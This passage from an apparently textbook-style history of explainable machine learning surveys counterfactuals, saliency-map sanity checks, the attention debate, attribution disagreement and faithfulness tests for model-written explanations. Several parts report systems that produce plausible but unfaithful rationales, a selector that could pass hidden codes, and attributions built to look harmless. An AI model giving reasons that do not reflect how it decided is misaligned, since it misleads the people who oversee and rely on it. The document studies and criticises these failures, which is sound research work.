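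The result depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT entrance exam, and asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. When d was the sum of squared changes, one student's counterfactual raised her grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, an impossible value. Grade-point averages vary over a much smaller range than LSAT scores, so even a large change relative to that range added little to d.

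They recommend instead dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much that feature typically varies, and adding up the results. This also tends to leave most features unchanged. With this method, the same student's counterfactual left her grade-point average at 2.7 and raised only her LSAT score, from 18.3 to 34.9.

A counterfactual can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues print results for five students. For the two black students, the counterfactual changed race as well as LSAT score, which shows that the prediction depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the same network had made their predictions. A counterfactual gives one way to change the outcome, and other features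 may also matter.

Their formula also treats features as independent, so a counterfactual may change one feature that in reality could not change without affecting another, and it ignores how much effort each change would take. The friend with a high income, a bad credit record and no guarantor could get the loan by finding a guarantor, which might take a week, or by repairing the record, which might take several years. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals so that they can choose.

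For images, the smallest change that alters the output may be useless as an explanation. Researchers had already found that changes barely visible to a person can make a network label a picture as something else. Wachter and colleagues point out that these "adversarial perturbations" are essentially counterfactuals. Seeing an almost identical picture that the network labels differently does little to explain why it recognised a dog in the original. They conclude that the altered example must be realistic as well as close to the original.

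For a loan, though, a counterfactual is easier to check than a list of scores. Anyone who can run the model can enter the changed application and see whether the decision changes, but no single run can confirm that income accounts for 11/24 of the decision.

### What people still use

SHAP and LIME remain in use in 2025 and 2026, mainly for models trained on tabular data, such as loan applications and patient records. Such data has a manageable number of features that readers can understand, and both methods can work with any model that produces a score. Counterfactuals suit decisions that people may want to contest or reverse. Anchors are more specialised. The Alan Turing Institute includes them in a catalogue of techniques but warns that they need a lot of sampling and that the program may fail to find a rule if the precision threshold is too strict. TREPAN is now mostly of historical interest,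 although researchers still develop new ways to extract rules from networks.

Language models are harder to explain with these methods. A long prompt can contain thousands of words, few of which mean much on their own, and the output is a passage of text. Before LIME or SHAP can score the words in the prompt, someone has to reduce that passage to a number, such as the probability of one word, and the explanation then covers only that number.

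## 2013 to 2026: testing scores that say which inputs mattered

LIME and SHAP score a model's inputs by running the model many times. Anyone with a neural network's weights can get scores faster by calculating the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a picture, this gives one number per pixel, and displaying the numbers as brightness produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Karen Simonyan and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2013.

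Computing a gradient requires inputs that can vary smoothly. The lender's rule can be rewritten as income × (record + guarantor − record × guarantor), where each feature runs from 0 to 1. This formula matches the original rule in all eight cases where every feature is either 0 or 1. For the approved applicant, whose features are all 1, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for both credit record and guarantor. A slightly worse credit record would not change her result, because she also has a guarantor.

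Those zeros are correct for small changes, but they hide that the program uses the credit record. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, starts from a baseline input that stands for "nothing present", such as a black picture. It moves to the real input in small steps, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the feature. For the applicant, with a baseline of 0 on everything, the gradient for income at a fraction α of the way is 2α − α², which averages 2/3. For the record and the guarantor it is α − α², which averages 1/6. These scores match the Shapley values that treated unknown features as absent, and they also add up to the total change in the output.

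### Heatmaps from a network that has learned nothing

A heatmap that highlights the outline of a bird can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" whether or not it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change.

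| Method | What it calculates | Heatmap after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The output's sensitivity to each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | The output's sensitivity to the last layer of image features | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Did not change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Did not change |
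| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looked similar, but positive and negative scores were scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from a baseline | Looked similar, but positive and negative scores were scrambled |

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than chance on new pictures. Its gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0, which could wrongly suggest that the network had learned to recognise the digit.

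Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM give the same picture for a working network and a ruined one, so they are useless for debugging. Adebayo and colleagues compare them with an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without a network. Its output closely resembles some of the heatmaps. The researchers also give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same as for a network trained on the real diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

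The case against integrated gradients and gradient × input is weaker, because their signed scores did respond to the damage. Their maps kept the bird's outline because multiplying by the input copies the input's shape into the map. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so it scores zero whatever the network does. Someone who looks only at the map's brightness could easily mistake the digit's shape for evidence about the network.

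Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A program that scrambled the weights into meaningless numbers and displayed them as a heatmap would pass, because its output would change with the weights. Researchers still use the weight test on new designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies pictures patch by patch.

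### The dispute over attention

Many networks that process text have an attention mechanism, which gives the words weights that add up to 1 and mixes the network's internal representations of the words in those proportions. These weights seemed to be a built-in explanation, and researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that treating attention weights as explanations was misleading. In one example, a network rates a film review as very negative, with an output of 0.01, and its attention weights are highest on the word "waste". They kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. The weights they found were highest on "was", and the output was still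 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

They found similar alternatives for many inputs across classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main exception was spotting diabetes in hospital records. When the network found evidence of diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. They also compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages for their main type of network ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

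The likely cause is that these networks read a text in both directions before applying attention. By then, the representation of "was" may contain information about every other word, including "waste". If two representations carry the same negative signal, how the network divides its attention between them makes no difference. Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network that processes each word separately. Its attention agreed much better with the gradients; average agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

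Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, although the same training produces them along with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests:

- give every word equal weight, to see whether the task needs attention at all;
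- retrain from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary by chance;
- freeze the attention weights and use them in a separate diagnostic model, to see whether they carry useful information;
- train a whole new model to make the same predictions with different attention.

They found alternative weights even with this last, stricter method, but those weights did badly on the diagnostic. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless for explanation.

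Both papers can be right. Attention weights accurately record one step of the computation, so they are faithful in the way a line of a trace is. That record is accurate even if other weights would have given the same output, just as the lender's trace was accurate even though the program could have checked the guarantor instead. Jain and Wallace concede that the network might never have produced the alternative weights. But their results undermine the inference from "this position got a large weight" to "this word caused the output", which people make when they look at highlighted words.

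*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use methods designed for that purpose instead of attention. This is sensible advice, but it isn't much help unless those methods give a consistent answer.

### Six methods, different answers

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal for which two explanations disagreed on whether the applicant's bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

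The interviewees compared the top few features, their order and their signs. They did not expect the scores themselves to match, since different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. Suppose one method's top four features for a loan are, in order, income (+), debt (−), savings (+) and age (+), and another's are income (+), debt (+), age (+) and credit record (+).

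| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both lists contain | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of chosen features, here income, debt and age | 1 |
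| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of those features in the same order | 3/3 |

The same two explanations agree perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on real data. On a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news articles, where most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

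Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient usually agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Under the lender's rule, the clean record scores 0 by the gradient, which measures the effect of a small change to this application, and 1/6 by integrated gradients, which compares this application with that of an applicant who has nothing. Both scores are correct, but a data scientist who treats both as "the importance of the credit record" will see a contradiction.

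People usually resolved such contradictions without working out what each method measured. In a separate study, 25 researchers and data scientists chose which of two explanations they would rely on, over several pairs. Their common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition means choosing the more plausible explanation. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. Those responses came from only 14 people, which is enough to show that the problem exists but too few to estimate how common it is.

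*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Such models might be easier to explain, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can share the same mistake. Developers can also build a model whose attributions look harmless even though its behaviour is harmful.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

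Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can fail at a basic task, predicting what happens when a feature changes. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Its members have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up as in Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, with the average output for the baseline as the starting value.
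- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Completeness ties the scores to the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the baseline is an income of zero, which gives no chance of approval. An applicant earning £40,000 has a 50% chance. Completeness requires income to score 0.5, whatever chance the model gives at other incomes. In one model, the chance keeps rising above £40,000, while in another it peaks at 80% for an income of £30,000 and is falling by £40,000. The applicant gets the same score from both, although earning more would help her with the first model and hurt her with the second.

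The theorem generalises this example. It applies when the feature can vary continuously around the input, the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and the family of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Under these conditions, for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, there are models that behave in each way and have the same score. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of telling the two behaviours apart better than by guessing.

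This is a worst-case result. Networks trained on real data might be regular enough for the scores to work anyway, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested such networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test is somewhat harsh, because it treats each pixel as a feature, while people who read heatmaps look at whole regions.

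People use SHAP scores to predict the effect of a small change, though SHAP's definition suggests the scores were never meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's estimate of how well the treatment worked.

The theorem still allows several approaches. If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. For extremely small changes to the input, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs and check the output. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, the output never changes by more than the feature does, and someone wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random trials detect such an effect with probability at least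 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials give at least 92%. The number of trials needed grows quickly when features can interact, and reaching 90% for ten features at once takes roughly 20,000.

Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring them as a group instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers models that are equally good but rely on different features. If salary and tax paid carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on salary and the next a model that relies on tax. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it cannot also be stable unless it leaves the two features tied. The four-line proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. The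 result matters for a regulator who wants one lasting account of how a lender decides, but a changed ranking can still be a faithful explanation of the new model.

### Feature values that guarantee the output

Instead of scoring features, a program can use logic to find a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever the other features are. The approved applicant has two such sets, {income, clean record} and {income, guarantor}. These sets resemble anchors but are stricter, because an anchor only has to hold for most of the altered inputs that a program samples.

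A program can find such a set by starting with all the applicant's values and letting each one vary in turn, much as ontology programs remove axioms. If it starts with the guarantor, income and a clean record still ensure approval, so the set doesn't need the guarantor. The record must then stay, because an applicant with a bad record and no guarantor would be refused. Income must stay too, which leaves {income, clean record}. Starting with the record would have given {income, guarantor}, so the user may need to see every set, as with ontologies.

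These sets are faithful by construction. Employment history never appears in one, because the lender's program ignores it, so letting it vary never changes the outcome. Together, the sets also show what could reverse the decision, because any reversal requires changing at least one value in every set.

Confirming the guarantee can take a lot of computation, because a program has to check that no combination of values for the released features changes the output. With 30 yes-or-no features, 10 of them fixed, there are about a million combinations. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 100 pixels fixed has 2^684. The check is easy for decision trees, because the program only has to look for a branch that fits the fixed values and ends in a different output. For neural networks the check is NP-hard, like calculating exact Shapley values, and finding a minimal set can take one check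 per feature, while finding the smallest minimal set is even harder.

Researchers have produced exact explanations for decision trees, for collections of trees, and for small neural networks such as classifiers of handwritten digits. Today's language models have billions of weights, far too many for this kind of exhaustive check. Even for a small image classifier, the set may contain hundreds of pixels, because it has to guarantee the label even for pictures that would never occur in practice. One compromise is to guarantee the output only for inputs close to the original. This makes the set smaller and the check easier, but it brings back LIME's problem of deciding how close is close enough.

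### Methods without an agreed target

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers keep inventing methods before defining what an explanation should achieve. They point out that feature-based explanations still have no agreed formal definition. Several tests of faithfulness exist, including Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, but they measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this ambiguity helped prolong the dispute over attention.

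Researchers used a language model to classify the claims of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. According to its classifications, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their objective, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Errors at that rate could explain small differences between these figures, but not the gap between 77% and 11%.

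They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Over half had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. About 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet 76% said the methods had been moderately or significantly helpful. Some respondents may well have found real bugs, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME, but people who cannot check an explanation cannot easily tell whether it helped or only reassured them.

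Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what question an explanation answers, for whom, and what result would prove it wrong. They consider counterfactual explanations a good example to follow because the objective is precise, although they note that a faithful counterfactual can still be useless if it requires someone to change their age. Bilodeau and colleagues had similarly concluded from their theorem that users should define the task before choosing a method.

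An obvious objection is that neural networks succeeded long before anyone had a theory of why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that builders of neural networks could at least measure whether predictions were getting more accurate, while explanation research has no comparable measure of progress. Their answer is convincing for general claims that a method "explains" a model, but less so for narrow uses such as detecting that a classifier relies on snow, because a developer can change the background and see whether the label changes.

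## 2016 to 2023: training models to write their reasons

A heatmap can highlight a bird's head without showing whether the head's colour or shape mattered, which a sentence can state directly. From 2016, researchers trained neural networks to write such sentences, mostly by having them imitate human-written ones. But the human writers were describing birds, games and texts, not how a network works, so a network could learn to write like them without learning to report how it reached an answer.

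### A classifier that describes birds

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. Introspection explains how a model determined its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". Justification explains how the visible evidence fits the output, for example that the bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes. They chose to generate justifications, which they thought would be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

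The data were 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five sentences describing the bird. A classifier, which was right 84% of the time, first named the species. A second network then received that name and the classifier's image features, and wrote a sentence one word at a time.

This second network had to learn to write sentences that were relevant to the picture and identified the species. It learned relevance by predicting each next word of the human descriptions. That training alone could produce a true but unhelpful sentence about a large bird with a white neck, which would fit a Laysan albatross as well as a western grebe. To learn to identify the species, the network wrote a trial sentence, and a separate classifier received only that sentence. The reward was the probability the classifier gave to the correct species, so a high reward required including distinguishing features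 such as the red eye.

Two experienced birdwatchers ranked the sentences that five systems wrote for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78. The second-best system, at 2.92, did not receive the photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. The birdwatchers therefore only slightly preferred explanations that drew on the photograph over a fixed definition of the species.

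Hendricks and colleagues also gave the writing network false labels. When it received a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured bird, its sentence included colours that were not in the picture. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues later acknowledged in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) that a network may learn to mention a feature common in a species without using the image. To address this, they generated 100 candidate sentences, used another network to check how well phrases such as "red beak" matched the photograph, and selected a fluent sentence whose phrases matched well.

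This makes the sentence more likely to describe the bird accurately, but no more likely to describe how the classifier identified it. If the classifier had recognised grebes by the water behind them, as the husky classifier recognised wolves by snow, the sentence could still mention the red eye.

### A game player with borrowed reasons

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) explained a program's moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, without requiring the explanations to be faithful to how the program chose them. A program can learn such a game by trial and error, estimating how much reward each possible move will bring. An accurate answer to "Why did you go left?" would be that left had the highest estimate, which tells most people very little. Ehsan and colleagues instead generated what a person might have said after making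 the same move. They state that these rationalisations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process".

Defenders of rationalisation argue that people accept made-up reasons, of the kind Nisbett and Wilson studied, as some insight into one another's minds. In one study, 53 people watched three robots perform the same task in a game and ranked them. The robot that rationalised its moves received the most first-place rankings, ahead of one that only announced its moves. The robot that displayed its numerical estimates came closest to reporting how it chose, but it received the most last-place rankings.

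In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) recorded 60 people playing the game. The game paused after each move so the player could explain the move aloud, which produced over 2,000 explanations. The researchers used these to train a network to translate the state of the board and the latest move into words, as other networks translate between languages. For a move to the left, it produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log".

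One version of the network received only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog, which was enough for a program to play well. Another received the whole board. Of the 65 people who compared their explanations, 48 had more confidence in the player with the whole-board version, while 15 preferred the other. The whole-board explanations were more detailed and seemed to show more planning. But they could include information from outside the small window, which a program that chose its moves from that window could not have used.

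The studies also couldn't test faithfulness, because the moves that participants watched, and that the network explained, were chosen by human players rather than a program. Even so, in an earlier part of the research, 128 people rated whether each explanation "helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did", and they rated the generated explanations higher than randomly chosen human ones.

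### Choosing the words before the answer

Researchers can also build a model so that its answer must depend on its explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did this with two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, called the rationale, and a predictor receives only those words. "Rationale" here means a part of the input, whereas Ehsan and colleagues used it for any humanlike reason.

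In one beer review that gave five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody had marked such phrases for the selector to learn from. The two networks trained together on reviews and their star ratings, trying to minimise

cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches

where a switch is any point at which the text passes from selected to unselected words or back. Four neighbouring words in the middle of a review involve two switches, while four scattered words involve eight. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for these reviews, so the penalties would be 8λ₁ and 20λ₁. Training therefore favours short phrases over isolated words.

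The average review had 145 words, which allows 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections of words. Training can only sample a few of these selections and make the ones with lower loss more likely. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which builds on this design, notes that estimates from such samples can vary widely because there are so many possible selections.

Lei and colleagues tested the selector on 994 reviews in which people had labelled what each sentence was about. For appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% of the words chosen by attention weights. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%.

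These scores measure agreement with what people expect. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance too, so a model could predict the appearance rating from words about taste. Lei and colleagues reduced this correlation by choosing which reviews to train on. If a model had still relied on taste, selecting the taste words would have been faithful but would have lowered the score.

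The design guarantees that the predictor uses no word outside the rationale. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that attention weights offer no such guarantee. But the rationale doesn't show how the predictor combined those words or why the selector chose them.

The selector is still an opaque network that has read the entire review. It could learn to pass on only the word "the" for favourable reviews and only "a" for the rest. The predictor could learn this code and give accurate ratings, and the penalty on length would encourage it. The rationale would contain every word the predictor used, but it would not explain why the beer got five stars. The high scores suggest that Lei and colleagues' networks mostly avoided such codes, but the design does not rule them out.

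### Explanations for half a million sentence pairs

A rationale can only repeat words from the input, so it cannot explain how those words are connected. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues wanted to train networks that could explain this, so for *e-SNLI* (2018) they collected explanations for an existing set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The premises came from image captions, and online workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, as *NILE* (2020) describes.

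In one pair, the premise is that an adult dressed in black holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

The 6,325 workers who wrote the explanations saw each pair with its correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of those words and some others. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each test pair. They graded 1,000 of the explanations by hand and estimated that just under 10% were wrong.

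The workers already knew the correct label, so they were justifying an answer they had been given. A network that imitates them learns to write what would justify a label, even if it predicted the label by a shortcut. Such shortcuts were possible because some words, such as "sleeping", appeared mostly in contradictions.

Camburu and colleagues argued that correct explanations are harder to produce from the hypothesis alone than correct labels are. On the first 100 test pairs, a network that read only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, but a similar network wrote only about 7 correct explanations. This is good evidence that a network needs the premise to explain the answer properly, but a network that explains its answer properly could still have chosen the label from the hypothesis alone.

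Whether it can do so depends partly on which comes first. Camburu and colleagues tried both orders:

| Order | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% | The two sentences |
| Explain, then predict | 81.7% | 64.3% | Only the explanation |

When the network predicts the label before writing the explanation, deleting the explanation would not change the label. The network produces both from the same internal representation of the sentences, but it may use different parts of that representation for each.

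When the explanation comes first, a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. The explanation is therefore faithful to that second step, as a rationale is in Lei and colleagues' design. Language models also write a chain of thought before answering, but their answers can still depend directly on the question.

The first network, which reads the sentences and writes the explanation, remains as opaque as Lei and colleagues' selector. It could choose "neutral" by a shortcut and then write a sentence of the form "Just because X doesn't mean Y", which workers often used for neutral pairs. The second network would then predict "neutral" from the sentence's form. A network given only the workers' explanations could recover the correct label 96.8% of the time.

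Camburu and colleagues concluded that explaining first gives more reason to trust that a network reached a correct label for the right reasons. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the explain-first network also had an attention mechanism. Without it, the share of correct explanations was 49.8%. They also selected the explain-first network for the quality of its explanations, but the predict-first network for the accuracy of its labels.

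### Snowboarding is, and is not, done outside

A model that explains itself can also contradict itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the explain-first model with attention:

1. They took an explanation the model had written and produced its opposite, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's usual form. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
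2. A network trained to work backwards received the premise and the opposite explanation, and wrote a hypothesis that might lead to that explanation.
3. They gave the premise and the new hypothesis to the original model and checked whether it wrote one of the opposite explanations word for word.

One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he was outside in the snow, the model answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. For the hypothesis that he was outside, it answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

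The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them and judged that 82% involved a realistic hypothesis, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the test set. The true number may well be higher, because the search counted only exact matches. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none, so ordinary inspection could easily have missed the problem.

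A contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a dog in a picture when asked one question and misses it when asked another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be accurate reports of what the model detected. The explanation that snowboarding is not done outside may also have been faithful to how the second network chose its label, because that network received only the explanation, and "contradiction" is a reasonable label to choose from it. The fault may lie in the network that wrote the explanation.

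### Looking for reasons the explanation left out

Researchers usually judged explanations on e-SNLI by their quality, but a correct explanation can still omit what determined the model's answer. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that automatic scoring was unreliable, so researchers typically compared 50 to 100 explanations with human-written ones by hand.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests for explanations that omit reasons behind a model's answer. The first inserts a word or short phrase into the input and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, and the explanation of the new answer mentions none of the inserted words, the test counts that explanation as unfaithful.

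For example, a premise described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention blue.

To find insertions, they trained a network to fill gaps in a text so that the text fitted a given label, then used it to generate words that fitted a different label. The network tried four candidates at each of four positions. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested versions of the language model T5 trained on three datasets: e-SNLI; CoS-E, which has common-sense questions with three possible answers; and ComVE, where the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. Each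 range below covers four versions, which differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and explanation, and whether the explanation was written with the answer already given.

| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with no mention of the insertion | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
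| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column reports what Atanasova and colleagues found when they searched for failures, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. Trying more insertions could have found more failures. They also concede that an insertion might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text, in which case an explanation that omits the inserted word could still be faithful. They expect this to be rare. The test can also miss unfaithful explanations, because it passes those that repeat an inserted word without treating it as a reason.

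Their second test builds a new input from only the reasons stated in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one example, the hypothesis was that people standing outside were having a chat before going into their work building. The model answered "neutral", explaining that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when the premise was reduced to "People are talking" and the hypothesis to "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment". The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original answer, which may have depended on the mention of the work building.

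For e-SNLI, the researchers could rebuild only 39–45% of the inputs, those whose explanations followed a recognisable form. The model's answer changed for 8–10% of all inputs, or roughly a fifth of those rebuilt. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, and the answer changed for 23–40% of inputs. Some of these answers may have changed because the rebuilt inputs looked unlike anything in the training data. They found no way to rebuild inputs for CoS-E.

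No version of the model was consistently more faithful than the others. Versions that wrote the explanation without first receiving the answer did slightly worse in most cases. These results don't refute the case for Camburu and colleagues' explain-first design, because Atanasova and colleagues' separate predictors received the original input along with the explanation and could ignore the explanation.

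Both tests compare a model's outputs with one another because the reasoning that actually led to a prediction is usually unknown, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out. A failure can show that an explanation left out a reason, but a model that passes may be consistent only on the inputs tested.

Researchers still use the insertion test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions per input. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) alters the explanation instead of the input. It prompts a language model to answer a question from the explanation alone, edit the explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, and then answer again from the edited version. This checks whether the answer follows from the explanation, but an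 explanation written after the answer was chosen could pass just as easily.

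## Separating faithful from plausible explanations, 2016 to 2026

The birdwatchers who ranked sentences about grebes could see the sentences and the photographs, but not how the classifier had recognised the birds, so their rankings could measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the word "faithful", for explanations that reflect a model's reasoning, back to 1985, and note that Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper on LIME reinforced its use. Yet they found that most researchers still did not specify whether they were evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and that some confused the two. They consider this dangerous. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case.

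### Ratings that reward persuasion

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) divides explanation methods into descriptive and persuasive. A descriptive method imitates the model as accurately as its format allows, for example with a decision tree of fewer than ten levels. A persuasive method gives up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. By this definition, even shortening an explanation to make it easier to follow counts as persuasion.

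Herman worried that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, people can rate an explanation higher because it fits their mistake. A loan officer who believes that the lender rewards steady jobs might prefer the false explanation about employment history to the true one about income. Researchers also tend to publish and copy the methods that score best, so the bias can grow without anyone intending to mislead users.

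Herman proposed separating the two aims. A researcher could first build the most accurate tree possible, perhaps with 40 levels, and then cut it to ten levels for the reader. Comparing the two trees would show how much accuracy was lost in simplifying.

Jacovi and Goldberg went further, arguing that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argued that a test should not depend on the correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to account for the mistake.

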